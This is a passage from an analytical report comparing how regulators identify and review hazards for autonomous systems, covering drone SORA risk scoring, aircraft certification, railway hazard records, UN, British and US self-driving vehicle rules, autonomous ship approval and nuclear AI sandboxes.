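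The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, in line with crewed aviation. A simplified version of the calculation limits losses of control to 10⁻⁶ / *D* per flight hour, where *D* is the average number of people a loss of control would kill. If *D* is 0.01, the limit is one loss of control per 10,000 hours. Over an area ten times as crowded, it is one per 100,000 hours. For collisions in the air, the target is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid other aircraft by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. Operators rarely need to do these calculations because JARUS has built them into lookup tables.

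### One flight through the tables

Suppose a company wants to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight to inspect a rural power line. The drone is 2 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and would fly 100 metres above the ground in uncontrolled airspace. Onboard software steers it along the line.

In Step 1, the company describes the operation. It maps the space for normal flight, a contingency volume around that space, and a ground risk buffer where the drone should come down if it leaves both.

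Step 2 gives the intrinsic ground risk class, on a scale from 1 to 10. The drone's size and top speed put it in the column for drones up to 3 metres across and 35 metres per second. The company must use the highest population density anywhere under the flight or in the buffer. Most of the route crosses fields, but the buffer includes part of a village with 400 people per square kilometre, so the class is 5. If the company moved the route so that the densest area had fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the class would be 4.

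Step 3 allows deductions for mitigations. The company can deduct one point if the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house, since most villagers are indoors. It can deduct another for a parachute that cuts the danger of an impact by about 90%, but only with supporting evidence such as tests. JARUS defines robustness as the lower of how well a measure works and how well the applicant has shown that it works. Even an excellent parachute therefore has low robustness, and gets no deduction, if the company only claims that it works. The final class is 4 without the parachute deduction and 3 with it. Operations with a final class above 7 are outside SORA.

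Steps 4 to 6 deal with crewed aircraft. Air risk runs from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft are very rare, to ARC-d, where they are common. JARUS's decision tree puts a low flight in uncontrolled airspace over the countryside in ARC-b. The company can try to lower this rating in Step 5, for example by restricting the hours of flight. In Step 6, the remaining risk determines how good the drone's system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft must be. ARC-b requires low robustness.

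In Step 7, the company combines the ground and air classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. Ground class 4 with ARC-b gives SAIL III.

Step 8 sets the requirements for containment, which means keeping the drone from flying outside the area planned for it. The company has to consider the ground within three minutes' flight at top speed, here 5.4 kilometres. If that area averages 2,000 people per square kilometre and has no large crowds, low containment is enough. With an outdoor festival of 50,000 people within a kilometre, a SAIL II drone would need high containment, a SAIL III drone medium and a SAIL IV drone only low. A drone with a lower SAIL needs stronger containment because there is less assurance that it will stay under control.

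In Step 9, the company looks up the level of robustness required for each of 17 operational safety objectives, which cover topics such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. One objective needs medium or high robustness at SAIL II, 10 do at SAIL III, and 16 do at SAIL IV. Generally, a declaration is enough for low assurance, medium assurance needs supporting evidence such as tests or operating data, and high assurance needs a competent third party to verify the result. In Step 10, the company compiles everything into a safety portfolio, which JARUS describes as a safety case.

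The same flight can score differently in Britain, where the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has adapted SORA for local airspace. The version in force until October 2026, set out in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, initially puts all uncontrolled airspace in ARC-c, even below 500 feet, because light aircraft there may be unknown to the drone's operator and may descend without warning. But it treats the space within 50 feet of a permanent structure, such as a power line, as "atypical" because most crewed aircraft would avoid it. A flight that stays within that space can qualify for ARC-a.

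| Flight plan | Air risk | SAIL without parachute | SAIL with parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARUS tables, 100 metres up | ARC-b | III | II |
| British tables, 100 metres up | ARC-c | IV | IV |
| British tables, within 50 feet of the line | ARC-a | III | II |

In the middle row, the parachute doesn't change the SAIL, because ARC-c means at least SAIL IV however low the risk to people on the ground. The CAA's *Submission of Operational Details* (2026) tells applicants not to claim mitigations that leave the SAIL unchanged, and says such claims are a common cause of rejection. The company would do better to fly closer to the line or produce evidence that few aircraft use the area.

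### What SORA leaves out

JARUS's method excludes damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, environmental and financial harm, and slow harms such as toxic emissions. It also excludes carrying passengers and the extra dangers of hazardous cargo. It does not cover people who take part in the operation, on the view that they should give informed consent. JARUS has left collisions between two drones for a later version.

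SORA's omission of damage to infrastructure is serious for the inspection flight, because the drone could hit the power line and black out a town. The SAIL would be the same whether the line fed one farm or a hospital. JARUS recommends assessing this risk separately with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure. National authorities can also consider other harms or demand measures beyond those in the tables, so a hazard's absence from SORA does not exempt the operator from dealing with it.

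SORA covers learned software only indirectly. JARUS designed the method for all levels of automation, but none of the 17 objectives specifically addresses training data or machine learning. If the drone's vision system mistook a road for the power line, the error would come under a general objective on system safety and reliability. At SAIL II, operators do not normally have to show that they meet that objective, although JARUS refers them to further guidance if the design has novel or complex features and little operating experience. By lowering the SAIL from III to II, the parachute could therefore reduce scrutiny of the vision system without making that error less likely.

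### Agreeing the requirements before gathering the evidence

JARUS identifies a natural break after Step 9, when the applicant knows the requirements and has proposed how to meet them but has not yet gathered all the evidence. It recommends contacting the authority as early as possible to reach agreement in principle, especially on the final ground class, the air class and the SAIL. This agreement may be only provisional, because some authorities cannot formally commit until they have reviewed the final evidence.

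Under the version of the British procedure in force until October 2026, the CAA made a formal decision on the applicant's SAIL. In the first phase, it charged a fee to assess the SAIL, then either approved it or issued findings for the applicant to address or appeal. The applicant needed this approval before paying a second fee and submitting evidence on containment, the safety objectives and collision avoidance in the second phase.

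The CAA wants the evidence for mitigations in the first phase, however, because mitigations determine the SAIL. Its 2026 guide, for instance, tells applicants to supply actual population figures rather than a promise to use official statistics. In the parachute example in the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex A*, an analysis report and a flight test report support a one-sentence statement of compliance. A company might therefore pay for parachute tests before it learns that the CAA disagrees with its air risk class.

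Applicants can sometimes reach agreement with less evidence. The CAA's *CAP 722J* (2025) defines a "compliance approach" as a table with one row per requirement. Each row needs only a sentence on the method and the titles of the expected documents. In July 2026, the CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) revised the British rules, with the main text starting on 1 October. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, the new guidance distinguishes between a declaration, an agreed compliance basis and full compliance evidence. Low containment now needs only a declaration, and medium containment only an agreed basis.

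For simple, repeatable flights, the regulator can do the whole assessment. The CAA's *GM1 to Article 11 Rules for Conducting an Operational Risk Assessment* describes predefined risk assessments, in which the CAA has already analysed a type of operation and specified the safeguards. The operator adopts those safeguards and checks that its flight fits the description, but makes almost no decisions about which hazards to assess.

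### Aircraft: how closely the regulator looks

A manufacturer seeking approval for a new type of aircraft first agrees with the regulator on a certification basis, the set of design requirements the aircraft must meet. The manufacturer's engineers then work out how each function could fail and how bad the effects would be. For large aircraft, no single fault may cause a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft. Such a failure must also be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

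No regulator can check all the resulting evidence. In Europe, the applicant divides the work into groups of related compliance tasks and proposes how far EASA should examine each one. EASA then decides. The CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, the British version of the same rule, lists the factors that the regulator must consider:

- novel or unusual features of the project, including how the applicant organises it;
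- the complexity of the design or of the work needed to show compliance;
- how critical the design or technology is to safety;
- the applicant's performance and experience in that field.

The CAA's guidance on applying that rule defines "risk" as the likelihood and impact of a failure to comply with the certification basis, not of an accident. According to the training firm Sassofia (2021), the regulator first uses the novelty and complexity of the work and the applicant's record to estimate the likelihood that a non-compliance has gone unnoticed. It then combines that likelihood with criticality to get a risk class. For a higher class, it reads more of the evidence and may watch tests.

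On a hypothetical aircraft, a conventional hydraulic pump is critical, but if the company has certified many similar pumps without trouble, EASA may examine little or none of the evidence for it. The same aircraft's camera system, which uses machine learning to find the runway, is novel, complex and critical, and the company has no record with it, so EASA would want to look closely. If the pump is the weaker design, this method will not reveal that, because a good record is only indirect evidence about the next product.

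In its responses to comments on a draft of *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*, EASA explained that it had left out weighting factors for novelty and complexity to keep the process simple. According to Sassofia, an item is rated either novel or not novel. A slightly modified camera and a new kind of vision system could therefore get the same rating, leaving EASA's specialists to judge the difference between them.

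As with ONR's sampling, the regulator's choice of what to examine does not remove any hazards from the manufacturer's list. The regulator can prescribe special conditions to add a hazard that the existing requirements do not cover. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* mentions this power.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records similar decisions in two kinds of document, one of which is the certification plan. In this plan, the applicant describes the design, lists the requirements and explains which tests and analyses will show compliance with each. The plan also identifies the work that the FAA may delegate to designees, the people and organisations it authorises to act on its behalf. Such delegation drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

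FAA staff open an issue paper when a significant question has no settled answer, for example because a feature is new or the FAA and the applicant disagree about a test method. The paper sets out the problem and each side's position, and staff update it until they reach a conclusion. If existing rules lack adequate standards for a novel feature, the FAA can issue special conditions, usually after public comment. Unlike EASA's risk classes, an issue paper records an argument about a particular hazard. But issue papers are often confidential, so outsiders may see a special condition without the reasoning behind it.

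Neither agency wrote its traditional requirements with machine learning in mind. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It builds on a 2024 concept paper in which EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how the component performs across them. For the runway camera, developers would need evidence covering rain, glare and worn markings, which an analysis of broken parts would not supply. The guidance helps a team find causes of failure, but the team still has to work out how each failure would affect the aircraft.

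### Railways: an open list with a rule for closing entries

European railways use a common safety method for risk assessment, which the European Commission set out in Regulation 402/2013. Britain has kept its own version. The method applies to technical, operational and organisational changes. The company that wants to make the change, called the proposer, makes most of the decisions.

The proposer first asks whether the change could affect safety. If so, and no national rule determines whether the change is "significant", the proposer decides using expert judgement, considering how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether staff could monitor it and whether they could reverse it. The proposer must also count recent changes that were too small to be significant individually, so that a company cannot avoid the method by splitting a large project into small ones.

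Suppose a train operator wants to replace drivers on a branch line with an automatic system that uses cameras to detect obstacles. A failure could kill people, and the technology is new to the operator, so the change is almost certainly significant. The operator must then identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enter them in a hazard record, the railway term for a hazard log.

Under the regulation's explicit rule for shortlisting, the operator need not analyse a hazard further if experts judge its risk broadly acceptable, meaning so small that further safety measures would be unreasonable. But the hazard must stay in the record, with reasons that an independent assessor can check. The experts must also consider whether all the broadly acceptable risks together exceed a defined proportion of the total risk. This addresses the problem Stanley and colleagues raised about adding up many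 small risks, although the regulation does not set the proportion.

For every other hazard, the operator can show that the risk is acceptable in three ways:

- **Codes of practice:** the operator follows a widely recognised standard that controls the hazard. This might work for doors that trap passengers.
- **A reference system:** the operator compares the design with a similar one that has proved safe in use and would still qualify for approval. An existing driverless line might serve for automatic braking, but not for obstacle detection if fences protect its track.
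- **Explicit risk estimation:** the operator estimates how often the harm would occur and how severe it would be. This is probably the only choice for a camera that fails to see a person on the track.

Explicit estimation can be demanding. Since 2015, the method has included design targets for technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills several people, the usual target is no more than one failure per billion operating hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running by 1,000 trains. The operator would have to rely on the system's design instead, perhaps adding a second kind of sensor and showing that the two sensors would not both miss the same person.

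An independent assessment body then checks how the proposer applied the method and whether the results are sound. The proposer usually appoints this body, which must not have worked on the design. The proposer can proceed without accepting every part of the body's report, but it must document its reasons for disagreeing. If the change also needs official authorisation, the authority receives the report as evidence.

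The procedure is weakest at an earlier step, when the proposer decides whether a change is significant. If the proposer decides it is not, it must record its reasons, but the regulation does not require an assessment body to review the change. The safety authority may find a mistake later, when it inspects the company. A company could therefore avoid the whole procedure by treating a new obstacle detector as a routine camera upgrade.

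### Fixed categories or an open list

The procedures differ most in who can change the list of hazards.

| | Drones (SORA) | Aircraft | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the starting list | The authorities, with two fatal harms | The manufacturer, from published requirements and its own failure analysis | The company proposing the change |
| Who can add a hazard | The authority, through extra measures | The manufacturer, or the regulator through special conditions | The proposer, often after a challenge from the assessor |
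| How a hazard gets less attention | A different flight plan or a proven mitigation lowers the score | Analysis shows minor effects; separately, the regulator may examine less of the evidence | Experts judge the risk broadly acceptable and record why |
| When the two sides settle this | Ideally before most of the evidence | In the certification plan, with later changes | During the assessment, before the change enters service |
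| What evidence follows | Declarations, tests or third-party checks, according to the SAIL | Compliance with every requirement | A code, a comparison or a risk estimate for each hazard |

Fixed categories make the outcome predictable. Before buying a parachute, the inspection company could use the JARUS tables to work out that the parachute would cut the number of objectives at medium or high robustness from ten to one. A small operator can do this without a team of safety engineers, and two operators with the same flight should get the same answer. JARUS also argues that fixed categories let operators and authorities match their effort to the risk. These are strong advantages when an authority has many similar applications to process.

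Scoring risk in bands makes the assessment less accurate. Areas with 51 and 499 people per square kilometre are in the same band, but going from 499 to 501 raises the ground class by one, which can raise the SAIL from III to IV. Applicants also have a reason to improve the score instead of reducing the danger. JARUS warns authorities to look out for applicants who extend the operational volume over land they do not intend to use in order to change the make-up of the area next to it. In the British example, a parachute that would make a crash about 90% less dangerous earns no credit towards the SAIL. Under an ALARP duty, the company would have to fit it anyway unless the cost was grossly disproportionate.

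The more serious objection is that a new hazard may fit none of the categories. A blackout caused by the inspection drone is easy to foresee, yet it falls outside the SAIL. Less obvious hazards, such as a vision system that fails only over fresh snow, may never reach the authority, because the score doesn't depend on them. Railway companies keep an open list to which they can add such a hazard as soon as someone thinks of it, and the assessor can ask why a hazard is missing. But an open list depends more on the imagination and candour of the company that writes it, and a proposer with little experience of machine learning could easily omit the vision failure too.

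Drone and aircraft authorities can require more than their standard rules do, so the categories are less rigid than they appear in the tables. For autonomous systems, a sensible compromise would be to keep the fixed categories for familiar dangers and require a separate, open-ended search for hazards arising from the machine's own decisions. SORA's extra guidance on novel features at SAIL II partly does this, but it works only if the applicant or the authority recognises that the feature is novel.

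## Rules for self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships

Makers of self-driving vehicles generally work from an open list, as railway companies do. The manufacturer searches for hazards and argues that it has dealt with them. The authority's role varies much more. Under new United Nations rules, the authority examines the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, the federal regulator mostly acts after a vehicle is on the road.

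A company building a driverless taxi for city centres might include fires and police cordons in its hazard log but not think of a fire hose lying across the street. A taxi that stopped on the hose could cut off the firefighters' water. Whether anyone notices the gap in time depends partly on where the company wants to operate.

### The UN rules and their start date

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving within a defined operational design domain (ODD). Some of these systems hand control back to a person at the edge of the ODD, and others never do.

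Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. China's representative said in January that her country was writing its own regulation from the draft, with more detailed provisions.

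Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the legal procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. The Global Technical Regulation needed only the June vote, under the procedure described in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it.

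### What the UN safety case must contain

The UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on tests with a pass mark. Japan's representative described them this way to the World Forum in March, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human and be free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists some of the general duties in the draft: the system must not cause collisions, must detect and respond to relevant objects, and must try to make unavoidable collisions less severe. The draft gives no figures for any of these.

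The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, reviewed the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation section by section. According to the review, the draft requires the manufacturer to describe the system and its operational design domain (ODD), explain its safety concept, and set out claims, arguments and evidence. The argument has to show that the manufacturer has set safety objectives, found and reduced the hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended use.

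An independent reviewer must also examine the safety case. The draft did not specify whether the reviewer could be a colleague from another department or what qualifications the reviewer needed. The European railway method at least rules out assessors who worked on the design.

The trade group objects that the draft mixes the argument that the vehicle is safe with the argument that it complies with each clause of the regulation. The criticism is fair, because the taxi company could match every clause with a document and still have no entry for the hose, since no clause mentions hoses.

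### Finding the scenarios

Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, including ordinary driving, critical moments and system failures. For the hose, these might include a taxi meeting it in normal traffic, braking for it with a lorry close behind, and losing its front camera just before reaching it. A team using the SACE method would also ask whether the taxi detects the hose and what action it selects.

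The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft doesn't say how many scenarios are enough, and so leaves manufacturers with an "infinite test space". The group would benefit from lighter requirements, but McDermid and colleagues described the same difficulty. Setting a fixed number of scenarios would not solve the problem, because a company could simulate 10,000 journeys without including a hose in any of them.

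Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible, and the January draft even covered the qualifications of the staff who run them. The trade group considers this excessive. Some scrutiny is necessary, though, because if a simulator represents the hose as a painted line, every simulated journey will appear safe.

After sale, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, report serious events and use what they learn to update the hazards they have identified. Waiting for crashes is a poor way to learn, so the European Commission has studied earlier warning signs. It tested simple measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the data came from human drivers,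 and a self-driving vehicle may crash when its following distance looks normal. This measure also would not detect a hazard such as a hose.

### What the authority can check and demand

The authority audits the safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards and learns from events, and assesses the test environments and the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, it also audits whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, so an assessor who thinks of such a condition that the analysis omits has good grounds to raise it. Sidley adds that authorities may require demonstrations or further testing to support a safety claim. The European Union's existing regulation for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, likewise combines performance tests with documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

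It is less clear how far an assessor can insist on evidence about a scenario that the manufacturer left out. A guidance document is supposed to help with such questions, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists its possible adoption for March 2027, which is after Regulation No. 185 could enter into force. The guidance will create no new obligations, so any power to demand evidence must come from the regulation.

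In April 2026 the engineering standards body SAE proposed wording for the guidance that would let an assessor name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them "under agreed upon protocols", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions of existing tests, within the ODD or beyond it, if the variations were reasonable and compatible with the test tools. A company whose simulator cannot represent a hose might argue that a request to include one is incompatible, and the assessor would then need a track test.

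Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests, although the draft Global Technical Regulation makes these optional for each country. The European Commission proposed guidance on how to choose the test scenarios. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the choice depends on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and assessors may also consider the system description and the safety claims. Assessors who chose tests only from the safety case would repeat its omissions, but they might find a missing hazard such as the hose if they started from the ODD and asked what else happens on city streets.

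In a September paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Authorities in different countries could therefore check different things before granting approvals that all of them must recognise.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that any country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft. It supports this with no survey of authorities, and it opposes review before deployment in the United States. The concern is still plausible, because an assessor who does not understand a system will find few reasons to withhold approval, even if the authority has the power to do so.

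### Hazards that the UN texts leave unsettled

Officials began planning a second phase of work in October 2026, and several of their papers concern hazards that the current texts cover poorly. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want clearer rules for handing control to a person. They warn that readers could interpret one provision as requiring the system to start handing over control whenever the user asks, even if the user is not ready to drive. Their amendments would require the system to keep the vehicle safe until the person has taken over.

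As part of proposed work on remote support, Britain suggests considering requirements for how a system performs when it does not get the support it expects. For example, a driverless taxi that reaches a fire hose in the road might rely on a remote worker to decide whether it should wait or turn round. If the mobile network is overloaded because of the fire, the taxi will not receive an instruction.

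Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. SACE requires engineers to distinguish perception errors from bad decisions, but they may be unable to do so with such a model. Japan also notes that failures can be hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It has proposed identifying the main issues before drafting any amendments.

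Another British paper considers whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments of the same system in different models, but the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer could both miss some hazards. For example, if the supplier tested its system on a saloon and the manufacturer fitted it to a tall van, the sensors might no longer detect a hose close to the bumper. The paper itself lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

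### Great Britain's authorisation test

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test to particular locations and circumstances, which limits the scope of each authorisation. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

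The Act leaves much of the meaning of "acceptably safe" to be defined in a statement of safety principles. Ministers must write the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with the vehicles than without them. After a call for evidence in 2025, the government published ten draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September.

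The two statutory aims can lead an assessor to different hazards. A fleet might prevent ten deaths a year because it never speeds, but cause one because it fails to see people in dark clothing. Road safety would improve overall, yet a careful driver would have seen some of those people. An assessor who compared the vehicle with a careful driver would therefore have more reason to press the company about dark clothing than one who looked only at total deaths. The same comparison would lead an assessor to consider parking on the hose, which few human drivers would do, even though it hardly appears in casualty statistics. The principles can therefore influence a shortlist without naming any hazard, depending on how far they let a company offset a new danger against an old one it has removed.

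*AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA working with the University of York, offered an earlier, more concrete starting point. It formed part of a proposal for developers to submit safety case reports. The team analysed road transport in general for hazards that could harm road users, and wrote safety goals to mitigate them. If every applicant had to address the same goals, none could overlook an entire group of road users. Developers would still have to identify the hazards specific to their own designs.

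HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) considered approval to "go anywhere" impracticable for the foreseeable future. It compared HORIBA MIRA's approach to American pilot schemes, in which companies test extensively in a specified area before operating there without a driver. It also wanted developers to state what the vehicle must be able to do and which equipment must be working. A taxi might be fit to drive in rain at night with every sensor working, but only in dry daylight after losing one. Stating these limits makes each set of hazards smaller, but the developer must then analyse what happens if a sensor fails while the taxi is driving in rain at night.

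Ministers still have to write much of the detail. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Shoosmiths expects secondary legislation and guidance on matters including type approval. Those rules will affect how much of its Regulation No. 185 safety case a company can reuse for British authorisation.

### The United States: certification by the manufacturer

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The law requires those standards to be objective, and none of them specifically addresses a fully driverless system. No federal safety rule for automated driving is in force, so manufacturers have no federal duty to write a safety case. NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes. It would probably learn about the hose only after an incident, and perhaps not even then if nobody crashed.

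Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the text internationally but opposes review before deployment in the United States. It argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff for such reviews, and that the reviews would delay technology that could save lives. It prefers a documentation rule under which NHTSA would check documents and audit companies. Consumer Reports (2026) wants independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts, and warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

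The disagreement is largely about who reviews the hazard list before the vehicle operates in public. An audit might find that a hose is missing from the list, but the taxis could already be in service by then. Review before deployment would protect the public better if the reviewers were competent, but otherwise it would mainly cause delay.

The trade group also fears that injured people's lawyers in the United States will obtain safety cases and use them as admissions, and it asks for protection against this. A company that expects a court to read its hazard log has a reason to leave out awkward entries, which would make the record that a regulator most needs incomplete. But full protection would also prevent an injured person from learning that the company knew of the danger and did nothing.

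Current federal work will not soon settle which hazards a safety case must assess. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on interactions with emergency responders. Much of its recent rule-making has removed old text. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) counts 14 such final rules published on 3 June. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

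Until then, the states decide who may operate. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026. Georgia and North Carolina require little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law, so no official would ask about a company's hazard list before its taxis began operating.

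Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a declaration of compliance and reports after deployment. The plan requirement means that every company must consider encounters with police. A company that writes the plan carefully might well consider fire crews and their hoses too. Texas, which adopted a permit requirement in 2025, sets brief conditions, such as a recording device. The District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver.

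California has the most elaborate system that Ahsan and colleagues found. It issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and a company that carries passengers needs approval from two agencies. Authorisation depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which lets the state restrict where a vehicle goes without finding every hazard there. The state can also suspend permits, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise after a crash in 2023. In Pennsylvania, the developer chooses the ODD but must reapply to expand it. These controls limit exposure to unknown hazards more than they help identify them.

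### Ships: agreement before the final design

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a voluntary code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code). It took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships. IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032. Each ship needs approval from its flag state, the country that registers it.

An owner first writes a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do and which tasks will fall to the machine, people on board or people ashore. The owner also defines an operational envelope, shipping's counterpart to the ODD, and fallback states for when the ship leaves the envelope or loses a function. The risk assessment starts from these documents. For an uncrewed cargo ship on a coastal route, the assessment should cover encounters with a small wooden fishing boat that reflects little radar and carries no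 transponder.

The approval process draws on IMO's 2013 guidelines for designs that depart from its ordinary rules. Early on, the flag state and the applicant agree on the basis for approval, including the requirements the design must meet and the analysis it needs. The flag state then reviews a preliminary design and the hazards identified so far. It can set conditions or ask for more analysis before the owner completes the design and tests it. For example, if an official asks during this review how the ship would detect a fishing boat, the owner can add a thermal camera before ordering the ship's sensors.

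The flag state's influence is limited because the code is voluntary. An owner who dislikes one country's questions may be able to register the ship in another, although countries along the route can set conditions for their own waters.

Under a 2020 circular on uncrewed and partly uncrewed ships, the Norwegian Maritime Authority expects a concept of operations and a preliminary hazard identification before the detailed design. The authority can then comment on the hazard list while it is still being drawn up, as well as on how the owner plans to address the hazards. This early involvement carries the same risk to the regulator's independence as ONR's.

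The European Maritime Safety Agency has also commissioned the classification society DNV to develop a method for the analysis, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). A team using RBAT divides the ship's mission into functions and asks how each could become unsafe and what the worst outcome would be. It then judges how well the remaining safeguards could prevent that outcome. RBAT combines severity with the strength of those safeguards, whereas an ordinary risk matrix combines severity with likelihood. This suits learned components, because likelihood is a weak guide to their risk.

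A team can still misjudge the safeguards. Suppose the ship's software misses the fishing boat, and the team counts an automatic alarm and a remote operator as two safeguards. If both depend on the same camera, fog could make both fail at once, so the team should count them as one.

### How much power the authority has over the list

| Regime | Who writes the hazard list | What the authority can do about a missing hazard |
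|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer | Challenge the scenario analysis, run tests or withhold approval before sale |
| Great Britain | The applicant, guided by the safety principles | Refuse or limit authorisation, or suspend it later |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer, if it chooses to write one | Investigate a defect after deployment |
| US states with permits | The manufacturer, plus any subjects the state requires | Refuse, limit or suspend the permit |
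| MASS Code | The owner or designer | Ask for more analysis at the preliminary design stage, or withhold approval |

An assessor who can only approve or reject the taxi will hesitate to reject it over one missing entry, such as a hose. The power to request a single track test would give the assessor a proportionate response. SAE's modest proposal on additional scenarios could therefore change more in practice than the formal power to withhold approval.

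None of these powers helps if the assessor has not thought of the hose either. Authorities could do better by telling each other about the hazards they find, and the UN has set up a workshop for countries to exchange experience with the new rules. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation insists that what an assessor learns from one company's system should not influence the assessment of a competitor's. That is reasonable for trade secrets such as sensor designs, but if it applied to hazards, an assessor who had read about a hose in one safety case would have to ignore its absence from the next.

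## Regulatory sandboxes in which regulators and developers chose the topics together

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and developers work through a proposed use together for a limited time, outside any formal approval decision. Regulators can then point out missing hazards early, rather than after the safety case is finished, when changes are expensive. ONR (2025) encourages dutyholders to bring novel ideas to sandboxes, where regulators can question and stress-test those ideas.

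ONR has led two sandboxes on AI in Britain's nuclear industry, the first with the Environment Agency in 2023 and the second in 2025–26. Participants used mock safety cases (partial, illustrative ones written to structure discussion) to work out what evidence a real project would need. Neither sandbox resulted in an approval or a full hazard analysis.

### How a panel chose the first two uses

In March 2022, ONR and an industry skills body, the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus, held the first meeting of an expert panel on AI. ONR asked the members to suggest uses of AI that "could be challenging to regulate", according to its *Regulation of artificial intelligence in nuclear* (2022).

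The panel met again in July with people from EDF Energy, Rolls-Royce SMR, Sellafield Ltd, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and three universities. The members had prepared examples, and ONR (2022) reports that they grouped similar ones together and selected two. In the first, AI would use data from a plant to support claims that the plant's structures were sound. In the second, AI would guide a robot's movements in real time.

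ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* is the main account of what followed. The two regulators write that the panel scored the examples but do not give the criteria. Since ONR had asked for uses that would be hard to regulate, a dangerous use that raised no new regulatory question would probably have ranked low. The regulators were also choosing from a list of examples supplied by the industry and academic members.

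### The mock safety case and the sprint workshop

The organisers first planned three workshops that would examine the safety case in increasing detail. They realised that this plan might reveal a serious problem only at the end, so they switched to a short "sprint" workshop to find the main issues, followed by "deep dive" workshops on selected topics. The project took eight months.

Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote the mock case and ran the discussions. An industry group, the Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum, paid for this work. The top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. It rested on three claims:

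- the requirements for the system are sufficiently defined;
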